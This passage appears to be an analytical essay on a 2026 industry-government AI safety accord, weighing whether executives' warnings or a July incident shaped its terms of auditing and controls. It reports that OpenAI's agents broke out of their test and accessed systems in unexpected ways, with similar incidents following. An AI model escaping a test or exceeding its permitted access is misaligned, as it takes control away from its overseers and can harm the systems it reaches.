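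The more pessimistic account is that the prize outweighed the warnings. Basu sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Trump got a ceremony at which the people who had frightened the public reassured it, and the companies got a government that could point to voluntary promises whenever somebody proposed a law. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a range of products that would let AI act more independently.

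What the companies have accepted so far favours the gloomier account. They agreed to auditors, who don't threaten any company's position in the race, but not to a shared limit on speed, which would. A defender can correctly reply that verification has to come first, because no lab would accept a limit that its rivals could secretly exceed. So the companies' next step will be more informative than their last. If the auditors are at work by the middle of 2027 and the companies still haven't agreed on any limit, the lack of verification will be a much weaker excuse.

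Either account may give the warnings too much credit, because the July break-in had already changed the politics. In June, when he had no such incident to cite, Amodei asked for mandatory tests and a power to block releases, but the administration let companies decide whether the government would review their models. The December commitments match the break-in much more closely than they match Amodei's June appeal. The new controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents had done this in July. The wording doesn't mention bioweapons, which Amodei had also warned about in June.

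The incident only partly explains the agreement among the labs' leaders, which came about two months later. The attack was easy to dismiss because it had done so little damage. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay shaped how people interpreted it, and the idea of evaluators with desks and laptops came from Amodei; people would not have got it from a hacking story alone. Similar incidents also came to light every week or two from late August, which kept people's attention on the subject.

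The warnings seem to have shaped the response more than they caused it. If OpenAI's agents had stayed inside their test, outside evaluation would probably have continued in some form, since four of the six companies had already worked with METR. But Trump, who thought the warnings were a hoax, would have been very unlikely to sign a safety agreement in response to another essay by Dario Amodei.
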